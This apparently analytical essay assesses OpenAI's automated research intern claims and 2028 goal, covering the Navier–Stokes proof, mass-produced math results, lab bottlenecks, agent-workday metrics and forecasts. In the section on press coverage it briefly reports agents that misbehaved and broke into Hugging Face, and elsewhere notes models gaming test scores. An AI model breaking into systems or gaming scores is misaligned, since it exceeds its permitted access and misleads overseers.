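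Moving from an intern to a full researcher also makes n much larger. OpenAI has not said how long a "large" project is, but one that would take a person three months has about 20 times as many working days as a three-day task for the intern. To be as likely to finish it, a system would need to cut its rate of lasting errors to about a twentieth by making fewer errors, correcting more of them, or both. At the pace METR measured in 2025, that improvement would take about two and a half years. OpenAI's own completion rates measure its progress more directly. The company could also shorten the chain by having people check the work at intervals, but then the researcher would not be fully automated.

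## Whether success at coding carries over to science

Downey also doubted whether agents that write good code would do as well in other fields. According to Heaven, OpenAI argues that coding agents can solve coding problems and other kinds of problem can be put into text or code, so the same agents should be able to solve those too. In March 2026 Pachocki wanted to keep improving the problem-solving of tools like Codex and bring it to new scientific fields, according to The Decoder.

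### The inference from code

Few people now dispute that agents can solve coding problems, though agents become less reliable as jobs get longer. The idea that other problems can be put into text or code is harder to assess, because most questions can be written down but the work needed to answer them can't. For example, a biologist can type out the question of whether a certain protein will bind to a certain target, but somebody usually has to make the protein and test it to find out.

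One of OpenAI's own benchmarks illustrates the difference. In November 2026 the company released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks about everyday laboratory work, compiled from real experiments with the enzyme design company Ligo. According to *AI科学家的最后一关* ("The last hurdle for AI scientists"), a 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, models receive images of gels, bacterial colonies and microscope samples, along with instrument readings. A model that interprets these well could save a biologist a lot of time, but people or robots still have to run the gels and grow the colonies.

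The argument also depends on the assumption that agents are good at coding because coding problems come as text. Another explanation is that computers can test code quickly and cheaply. When a program crashes, the agent gets the error within seconds and can try again. Automatic checks also help in training, because a lab can give a model thousands of puzzles and reward the answers that pass. If quick checks explain most of the success at coding, agents should do well in other fields that have such checks and progress more slowly in those without them.

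In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), Marinka Zitnik, who studies AI for biomedicine, distinguishes checking mathematics and code from testing biomedical hypotheses. Computers can check a mathematical result or a program at negligible cost, so it makes sense to generate many candidates and keep the best. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result may settle only part of the question. Zitnik is still hopeful about automated science, and notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems. She proposes that AI review hypotheses as new results come in, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

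A little arithmetic shows why the cost of a check matters so much:

Checking cost per right answer = cost of one check ÷ share of candidates that are right

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is right. Finding a right answer then takes about $10 of checking if each check costs one cent, and about $500,000 if each costs $500. A better model can lower the total by guessing better, and so can a cheap test that removes the worst candidates first. Slow checks therefore make guesswork much more expensive, but they don't rule out automated science.

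### The parts of a research project

Coding tests usually supply the problem and end when the program works. A research project also includes choosing the question and deciding what the result means. The table compares the parts of a project in mathematics and in laboratory biology.

| Part of the project | Mathematics | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Judgment about what would be important or lead to new ideas | The same judgment, limited by what the laboratory can afford to test |
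| Forming a hypothesis | A conjecture, which a computer can sometimes refute by finding a counterexample | A proposed mechanism or molecule, which software can screen roughly |
| Designing and running a test | A search for a proof | An experiment that can take days, months or years |
| Judging the result | An automatic check of whether the proof is correct, then judgment about its importance | Controls and repeated experiments, then judgment about what the result means |

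Even in mathematics, a computer can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. Business and policy, which were also on OpenAI's list of subjects, are in some ways harder than biology, because a government can't rerun events with one thing changed, as a biologist can with an experiment.

### Mathematics in 2026

The best evidence for OpenAI's argument comes from mathematics. Pachocki told Heaven in March that an automated mathematician would be relatively easy to build, but that it was not a priority. The mathematician Daniel Litt had earlier been less confident, telling Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required".

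Six months after Pachocki's remark, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The agents proved that this breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that begins at rest.

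OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They asked some groups to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. In roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

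A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. Credit for the result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says he heard that OpenAI adopted his method after learning of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

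People played a substantial part in the search. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* described the agents as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared his team's role to that of a bumblebee carrying information between groups. The researchers also decided when to drop the other problems, a choice that a fully automated researcher would have to make itself.

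They were much less involved in OpenAI's next release. On 6 October the company published 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and a single agent had produced almost every one from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies about 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000.

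OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it got a publishable result on about 9% of them. A success rate that low would be unsustainable if every attempt required a laboratory, but a failed proof can be discarded with little loss. Errors also surfaced quickly. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for advanced mathematics.

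Some of the solutions countered doubts about the model's creativity. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favorite trick was to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reported that OpenAI's model had used the trick, along with two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". The model had started from a human idea, but Sauer had also earned his reputation for the trick by applying it in unexpected areas. Another mathematician, Tim Santens, had thought of one of the other results as "complete science fiction".

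The October results were also varied. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%), even though counterexamples can be the easiest kind of result to find by brute search, since one exception refutes a general claim. More results followed through the autumn. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder wrote that within a few months AI systems, and people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems, and considered this unprecedented in the history of science.

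These results show that agents' abilities extend well beyond programming. They are weaker evidence about biology, because mathematics, like programming, allows quick checks that make it easy to learn by trial and error. But quick checks can't explain everything the agents did. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and the Lean check of the Navier–Stokes proof came after the search was over. For most of those 88 hours, the agents and researchers had to judge which unfinished ideas were promising, a skill that would also be useful in a laboratory.

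### Proofs that nobody yet understands

In mathematics, too, a proof can pass an automatic check before people understand it. On 20 November Alpöge used one of Anthropic's internal models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof exists only as an enormous Lean file. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. He put a human-readable proof about the Euler equations first and the Riemann proof last, and expected it to take some time to work out the strategy behind the Riemann proof.

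Tao (2026) had explained why this matters in a post on the social network Mastodon on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change weather forecasting or climate models, since engineers already know well what their simulations can and cannot do. He valued the problem more for the new mathematics that people might develop while solving it, and worried that a solution produced mainly by AI could spoil it as a source of further advances.

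The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended the October results against the complaint that they were useless. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he said he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but was sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all of them could use those ideas to do new things, some of practical value. He acknowledged that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding AI-generated mathematics, according to Bug.hr's *OpenAI objavio rješenja za gotovo 400 matematičkih problema*.

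An automated researcher might not need people to understand each result before it moves on, because once a theorem is proved, a machine can use it in the next proof. But a person or system still has to choose which theorem to try next, and mathematicians rely heavily on understanding why earlier proofs worked to make that choice.

### Planets and proteins

Two searches for planets show how the work changes when results take a long time to check. *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra* (Faisal, November 2026) describes amateurs who used OpenAI's tools to search public NASA data. One of them, Kevin Bond, is an engineer at OpenAI. He had Codex build a program to scan about 100,000 stars for transits, the small, regular dips in brightness when a planet passes in front of its star. Codex compared published methods for finding transits and combined them in the program.

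The program flagged more than 200 signals. Ten came from planets that astronomers had already confirmed, so it was finding the right kind of signal. Two stars that were not on the Kepler telescope's list of promising objects stood out, and Vishal Gajjar of the SETI Institute found the same dips in brightness in his own search. The other amateur, Ethan Byrd, used OpenAI's Astra model to survey data on about 19 million stars. His first pass produced 49 candidates.

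None of the new candidates is a confirmed planet. Two stars that pass in front of each other can produce a similar dip, as can a temperature change aboard the telescope. Ruling these out requires further observations, which can take months or years. By late November, Byrd had submitted one of the 49 candidates to researchers on the telescope's team, and two more were waiting. OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra* presented the candidates only as targets for professional astronomers to examine more closely.

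A person described the goal, and AI then did most of the programming and the first checks. This saves labor, since such searches used to need a team. But professional astronomers now have a longer list to check with no additional telescope time, and nobody will know for a while how much of the list is worth keeping.

Protein designs can be checked faster, and an experiment by Anthropic shows how screening can make the checking affordable. Claude generated 318,000 designs in 64 hours, according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026). After screening, a laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 met the binding target Anthropic had set in advance. Without screening, the laboratory would have had to test about 1,500 times as many proteins.

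About 8% of the tested designs therefore worked, close to the share of problems on which OpenAI's model produced results in October. How good that rate is depends on how hard the target was. Binding is only the first thing most useful proteins have to do. A drug must also be safe and reach the right part of the body, and those qualities take much longer to test.

A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found the same imbalance across science, with researchers using AI a great deal but getting less help from it in the laboratory. Hall explained this finding in Scientific American, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. According to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), the report's message is that hypotheses have become easy to generate and experiments are the new bottleneck.

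Such a bottleneck limits how much even an excellent AI can speed up a project. Suppose laboratory work takes half of a project's time, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project still takes 55% as long as before. If laboratory work takes only a tenth of the original time, the project takes 19% as long.

Robots could speed up the laboratory work. Automated laboratories already run experiments around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. They still break down, as the title *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) suggests. Robots can also run more cell cultures at once, but they can't make the cells grow much faster.

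### Anthropic's disputed discovery

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in giving agents a whole program of research. In 2026 it opened a molecular biology laboratory in which Claude agents read about hard problems and propose conjectures, and human scientists run experiments on what the agents report. In September the company announced the laboratory's first discovery. The agents had found an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026).

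According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes a report from MIT Technology Review, the search took 950 agents 21 hours. The agents noticed a repeating pattern around a known enzyme; they did not find a new DNA sequence. Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR, a widely used gene-editing tool.

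Some biologists were angry. One wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what it does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The history of CRISPR supports the biologist's point, because researchers saw its repeats in bacterial DNA years before they knew that the repeats were part of a defense against viruses. They turned the system into a tool later still.

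Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different objection, saying his team had already discovered the pattern. He had often discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies it. If the company is right, the overlap still casts doubt on its claim to have been first, but it reflects well on the agents, which picked out a pattern specialists had thought worth studying.

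No program could have settled this argument the way Lean settles whether a proof is correct. To decide whether the agents had made a discovery, people had to know what other laboratories had found, including work that might not yet be published, and agree on how much of a biological system an explanation must cover to count as a discovery. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of an article about the affair, questioned whether the word "discovery" suits an AI system. It contrasted the companies' view of AI as a discoverer with the view that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools.

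Standardized tests of whole projects avoid disputes over novelty because their designers choose the question and list in advance what a good answer must contain. Agents left out required steps in both Ai2's tests and *FrontierChallenge*. Slow laboratories can't explain these omissions, because neither set of tests involved laboratory work.

### What Pachocki conceded

Pachocki made two concessions in the March interview that bear on the argument from coding. The better-known one was that he would not let AI design a complex software system by itself, even though software is where agents are supposed to be strongest. A computer can quickly test whether a program runs, but finding out whether it was well designed may take a year of changes and additions. So even in coding, agents had succeeded first at the parts that can be checked quickly.

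He also accepted that some people did not yet find the tools useful. A scientist who spends most of the week writing code for data analysis has more to gain from Codex than one who spends it at a laboratory bench. OpenAI's staff do an unusual amount of their research in code, so the fact that they use Codex all day is weaker evidence that it will help researchers everywhere.

The concession about design may already be out of date. In September OpenAI described the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which was newer than anything Pachocki had used in March. A long proof is also a complicated design whose parts have to fit together. But unlike a proof, which only has to be correct once, a research system has to keep working as people change what they want from it.

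### Research on AI itself

AI research is closer to mathematics than to biology in most of these respects. Its experiments run on computers, and many produce a numerical score, such as how many test questions a model answers correctly after a change to its training. An agent can run dozens of small experiments in a day and compare the scores. OpenAI's argument from coding is therefore strongest for AI research.

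Results get harder to check as the questions get bigger. Training a large model can take weeks and a lot of money, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. A score can also mislead if a model learns to do well on the test without getting better at what the test was meant to measure. No single score shows whether a model is safe to release.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and evaluated the results in September 2026, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*. The company expects its 2028 system to generate research questions too. The year's successes offer little evidence about that ability. Mathematicians had posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before any agent worked on it, OpenAI chose which 4,000 problems to give its model, and the amateur astronomers decided to look for planets. Anthropic's agents had more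 freedom to decide what was interesting, but biologists are still arguing about what the agents found.

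## Whether OpenAI met its 2026 goal and can meet the 2028 one

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. It also reported "strong progress" toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The post included figures on how OpenAI's staff used agents, and the company published more in November, so readers can check part of the claim.

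### The new definition of the intern

In March, Heaven's article described the intern as a system that could take on "a small number of specific research problems" by itself. In September, OpenAI defined it as one that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". The tasks were about the same length in both descriptions, up to a few days of a person's work.

The goal changed in how much help the system could have. An agent that gets stuck, receives a hint from a researcher and then finishes has worked under human direction but not by itself. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks over the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, and those successes would not count under the March wording.

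In another way, the September definition is harder to meet. A system that solved only three or four carefully chosen problems could have met the March description, and OpenAI's mathematical results in October showed that it had such a system. The September phrase "well-defined research tasks" covers much more of a lab's ordinary work. Human direction can also be light. For example, a supervisor might only assign the task and read the result.

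When Pachocki described the goal on the October 2025 livestream, he hoped for interns that would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", which a system could do even if it needed help several times a day. OpenAI wrote in September that its findings fit a "broader impression many of us have internally" that agents were speeding up research. That impression is believable, but it is not a measurement. OpenAI has a good case that it met the goal as Pachocki first described it, but a much weaker one if the intern has to finish ordinary research tasks lasting several days by itself.

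The description of the 2028 system matters more, and it is also open to interpretation. OpenAI now wants an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision". In March, Pachocki had said that people would be in charge and set the goals, but supervision can also mean checking the work and correcting it along the way. If OpenAI interprets the phrase as generously as it did "human direction", it could declare the 2028 goal met with a system that still needs regular help.

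### What OpenAI had measured by September

OpenAI measures agent effort in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent's running time. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The comparison covers everyone in the research organization, including people who build its computing systems or manage projects.

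The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so its own costs may be lower. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that median spending had stayed around $150 a day from June into July and then roughly quadrupled by late August. He guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

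OpenAI also sorted the agents' work using Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. It measured the work in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January, most tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of what the agents wrote.

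Counting tokens understates planning, because a decision to drop one line of research and start another might take half a page, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines. But besides counting tokens, OpenAI stated directly that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Some of the better evidence that agents had become useful came from OpenAI's internal technical support. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments reported falling attendance in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in a main channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had absorbed the questions. This evidence is more credible because researchers don't stop asking for help just to improve a metric. But it concerns troubleshooting,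 which is very different from choosing an experiment.

To measure success, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes of researchers' tasks, which were grouped by how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out uncertain outcomes makes the results more reliable but also removes some of the work that matters most for the 2028 goal, such as choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove good or bad.

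Automatic grading can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that many of the changes AI agents made to software passed the automatic tests but were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. METR did not regard this as a fundamental limit on the agents, which might do better with more feedback, but it warned that a simple reading of test scores could overstate the agents' usefulness. OpenAI's figures come from real work, which helps, but they still depend on an AI's judgment of whether that work succeeded.

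### The November figures

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimated how often agents finished tasks without a human stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

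The results varied greatly by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Some of the difference is probably because an agent monitoring a training run can repeatedly check the same few measurements for known warning signs, while code that serves a model has to be fast and fit into a large existing system.

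OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October, so better models may not explain the whole improvement. As researchers learn which jobs agents do well, they hand over more of them, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. But in September OpenAI had reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would lower the success rate.

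### Testing the compounding formula

These figures can be used to test the formula behind Downey's objection, in which an agent finishes a long job only if it succeeds at every part. If the shorter tasks typically take three hours and the longer ones six, a longer task consists of two three-hour stretches. Under the formula, an agent with a 46% chance of getting through each stretch would finish the whole task 21% of the time.

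| Month | Unaided completion, 2–4 hours | Formula's prediction, 4–8 hours | OpenAI's estimate, 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 21% | 35% |

In both months, agents did much better on the longer tasks than the formula predicts. The gap would be very large for the intern's longest tasks, which take three working days (24 hours), or eight three-hour stretches. If agents succeeded at each stretch 46% of the time, they would finish only about 0.2% of these tasks, and OpenAI could not plausibly claim to have an intern for such work unless people helped it constantly.

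Hamilton fitted METR's data with curves that allow the failure rate to fall as a task goes on. A curve of this kind drawn through the two October figures gives a higher estimate, about a 15% chance of completing a three-day task unaided. Its shape value is about 0.44, closer to the value for people (0.37) than to those for the best models in METR's data (0.6 to 0.9). But two points are very few for fitting a curve, and both depend on the assumed times of three and six hours.

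No published success rate establishes whether OpenAI met its 2026 goal. The longest tasks that OpenAI discussed in the text of its September post would take a person four to eight hours, as would the longest in press accounts of the November figures. There is therefore much better evidence that agents can do tasks that take a person a few hours than tasks that take several days, though the definition of the intern includes both.

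Several things could explain why length matters less than the formula predicts. Agents may notice and fix their mistakes. The estimates of human time are also rough, and if some three-hour jobs are misclassified as six-hour ones, the two groups will look more alike than they are. And a task that takes many hours does not always involve many difficult steps, since watching a training run for eight hours might mean repeating the same easy check a hundred times.

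The choice of tasks probably affects the success rate too. A researcher with a tricky six-hour problem may keep it and give the agent a six-hour job that looks routine. The 35% success rate would then describe only the jobs researchers thought suitable for an agent, and the rate for all six-hour jobs in the lab would be lower. The intern would be no less useful, since choosing suitable work for it is part of a supervisor's job. This selection is more of a problem for the 2028 system, which is supposed to carry out a whole project, including the parts a researcher would now keep.

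If task length explains only a little of the agents' failures, the agents must also fail at many short tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made this argument from OpenAI's data. Forecasters often extrapolate from METR's tests to estimate the length of task that the best models can complete 80% of the time. Naam calculated that this method gave 26.7 hours for 1 September, 133 times the figure he derived from OpenAI's internal data. His figure must therefore have been about 12 minutes. The curve through the October figures gives about ten minutes.

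Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the extrapolation was still 33 times OpenAI's figure. He attributed the rest to real work being messier than tests, whose designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Naam also addressed the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If a fifth of the jobs researchers delegate cannot be done as described, perhaps because the bug is in somebody else's system, no agent will reach 80% success at any task length. The 12-minute figure is therefore a fair reason not to rely on agents without checking their work, but a poor measure of the hardest work they can do.

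### Agent effort and research speed

Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that OpenAI's agents produced "more than three days of research output" for each day its researchers worked. But OpenAI had counted the agents' running time, not their output. Eight hours of running time adds one agent-workday to the total, whether the agent pursued a hopeless idea or found an important bug. A researcher can also run four agents at once and use the work of only one.

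Smaller outlets were more careful. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, said the data did not show that research had become three times faster. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* said agents had clearly taken on much more of the daily work, but it was unclear whether scientific output had grown as much. Gear Live (2026) wrote that "a bigger token bill is not a discovery", and pointed out that OpenAI itself had warned that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its activity figures.

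The reason is partly arithmetic. A project speeds up only as much as its slower parts allow:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work unchanged + share made faster ÷ how many times faster)

Suppose that agents make three quarters of the work ten times faster and leave the other quarter unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 32.5, with 25 days for the unchanged part and 7.5 for the rest. The whole project would go about three times faster. The unchanged part would grow from a quarter of the schedule to more than three quarters. Even if agents did their share instantly, the project would still take 25 days.

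OpenAI expected the same pattern in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort. Computing power is another limit. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. An agent can write ten experiments in the time a person needs for one, but the experiments can't run until chips are available.

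By October, agents averaged 5.7 workdays of running time per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The researchers themselves valued the agents more modestly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, each is about 1.7 times as productive. That is only a rough estimate, because a team could choose to lose the people it would miss least and people are not very good at judging such trades.

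Outside estimates are in the same range. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from earlier in 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on overall progress would have been smaller. These estimates are all well below the ratio of agent time to human time, but a lab that did research 1.6 times faster would gain more than seven extra months of progress a year.

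### How others reported the milestone

Kahn made two other mistakes that affected his portrayal of the intern. He wrote that successful tasks which "took agents between four and eight hours" often needed help, but the hours are OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would take, and an agent might finish much sooner. He also wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours, when only one had. But he did report that people still set the priorities and that agents did little high-level planning. He also noted that the heaviest users spent more than ten times as much as the median researcher. A few researchers had learned to manage many agents, while most used them more sparingly.

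Engadget reported the achievement as OpenAI's claim and gave the definition of the intern in full, but did not judge whether the company had met its goal. It gave more attention to the timing. The announcement came a day after OpenAI had acknowledged another incident of misbehaving agents, and after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* also discussed the milestone alongside the summer's safety problems, and stressed how often agents needed human input on difficult tasks.

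Cawley's September article in TechRadar was lighthearted about the intern and included the line "This intern cannot make coffee". The site's November article was more serious but less accurate. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) contrasted the 79% result with agents that "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". The 25% success rate counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, so agents may have completed some of the other 75% after a researcher stepped in.

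OpenAI put the 90th percentile of its researchers' daily compute use at $23,000, valued at list prices. The same article described this as the bill that top researchers ran up, but nobody paid that amount, and one researcher in ten used more. The figure had more than doubled since September, while the median had risen 62% to $2,400. OpenAI gave several possible reasons for increases like these, including more activity and more expensive models, so the increases do not show that researchers were getting twice as much done.

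Willison was more interested in the language. He called 6 September "RSI day at OpenAI", after the initials of recursive self-improvement, and added, "I think it's their new AGI." Altman had said on the livestream that AGI had too many meanings and that an automated researcher made a better target. Willison's comparison is a good one because recursive self-improvement has some of the same vagueness. A lab could use the term for any tool that helps its staff build the next model, or only for a system that needs no staff.

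### Doubts about 2028

The Information questioned the 2028 date the day after the October livestream, in an article headlined *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?* Its reporter, Stephanie Palazzolo, linked the target to OpenAI's heavy investment in coding models, which could take over researchers' tasks such as solving math problems and running experiments. Agents improved greatly at both over the next year. Downey declined to make a prediction in Heaven's article, which was reasonable since he had not yet tested the newest models.

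Pachocki described recent progress as surprisingly slow around the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but also promised big leaps ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*. The article noted that a growing number of AI researchers consider large language models a dead end and want new designs. If they are right, more computing power and better training would not be enough to produce an automated researcher by 2028.

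That view was easier to defend in April than by the end of the year. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published nine days after the livestream, forecast small discoveries by AI in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. A solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 was far more than a small discovery, so OpenAI's forecast was too cautious about mathematics. But mathematicians had chosen that problem, and an automated researcher will be much less useful if people have to choose every problem for it.

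In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's own researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. The Rundown AI reported that they credited people with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

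The account of GPT-6.2 Astra is important because it concerns generating ideas, which had been the clearest weakness of OpenAI's models in August 2025. It is hard for outsiders to assess because "helped generate" could mean that Codex proposed an idea nobody had considered, or that it ran the experiments from which a person got the idea. Neither would amount to choosing a research program, but proposing the idea would come much closer.

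If agents fail at a constant rate for each hour of human work, OpenAI's figures imply that this rate roughly halved between March and October, which is close to the pace in METR's earlier tests. As a rough projection, if that pace continues for the 17 months from October 2026 to March 2028, OpenAI's agents will have an even chance of completing, unaided, a task that would take a person about two working days. The flatter curve through the same figures gives about seven working days.

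Either result would fall well short of a research project lasting months. This is a projection from four percentages, and OpenAI's warning about changes in delegation applies to all of them. It also does not account for a lab dividing a project among many agents that check one another's work, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem. But it suggests that progress must accelerate for OpenAI to have a researcher that completes large projects with little help by March 2028.

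### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects such an acceleration. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, all the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had put the chance of such a system before 2029 at only 50%. On the new forecast, OpenAI would meet its 2028 goal a few months early.

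The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. METR had published an assessment of that kind about Anthropic five days earlier. It found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Rundown AI reported. METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the increase, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The faster progress may also not extend to research with less clearly defined goals.

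Anthropic's measurements suggest the same thing but have similar weaknesses. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate relied partly on Claude's own ratings. It is also not comparable with OpenAI's unaided completion rates, because a supervisor could step in.

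Naam, a futurist and novelist who had already argued against the idea of a sudden takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), thinks forecasters should now give more weight to data from inside the labs. In his view, OpenAI's internal figures improved much more slowly between June and October than the original *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's tests would predict. He also called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. The criticism is fair, because the strongest evidence for an acceleration comes from the lab that has published the least detail.

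METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Naam credited METR with understanding the gap between its tests and real work and trying to close it.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

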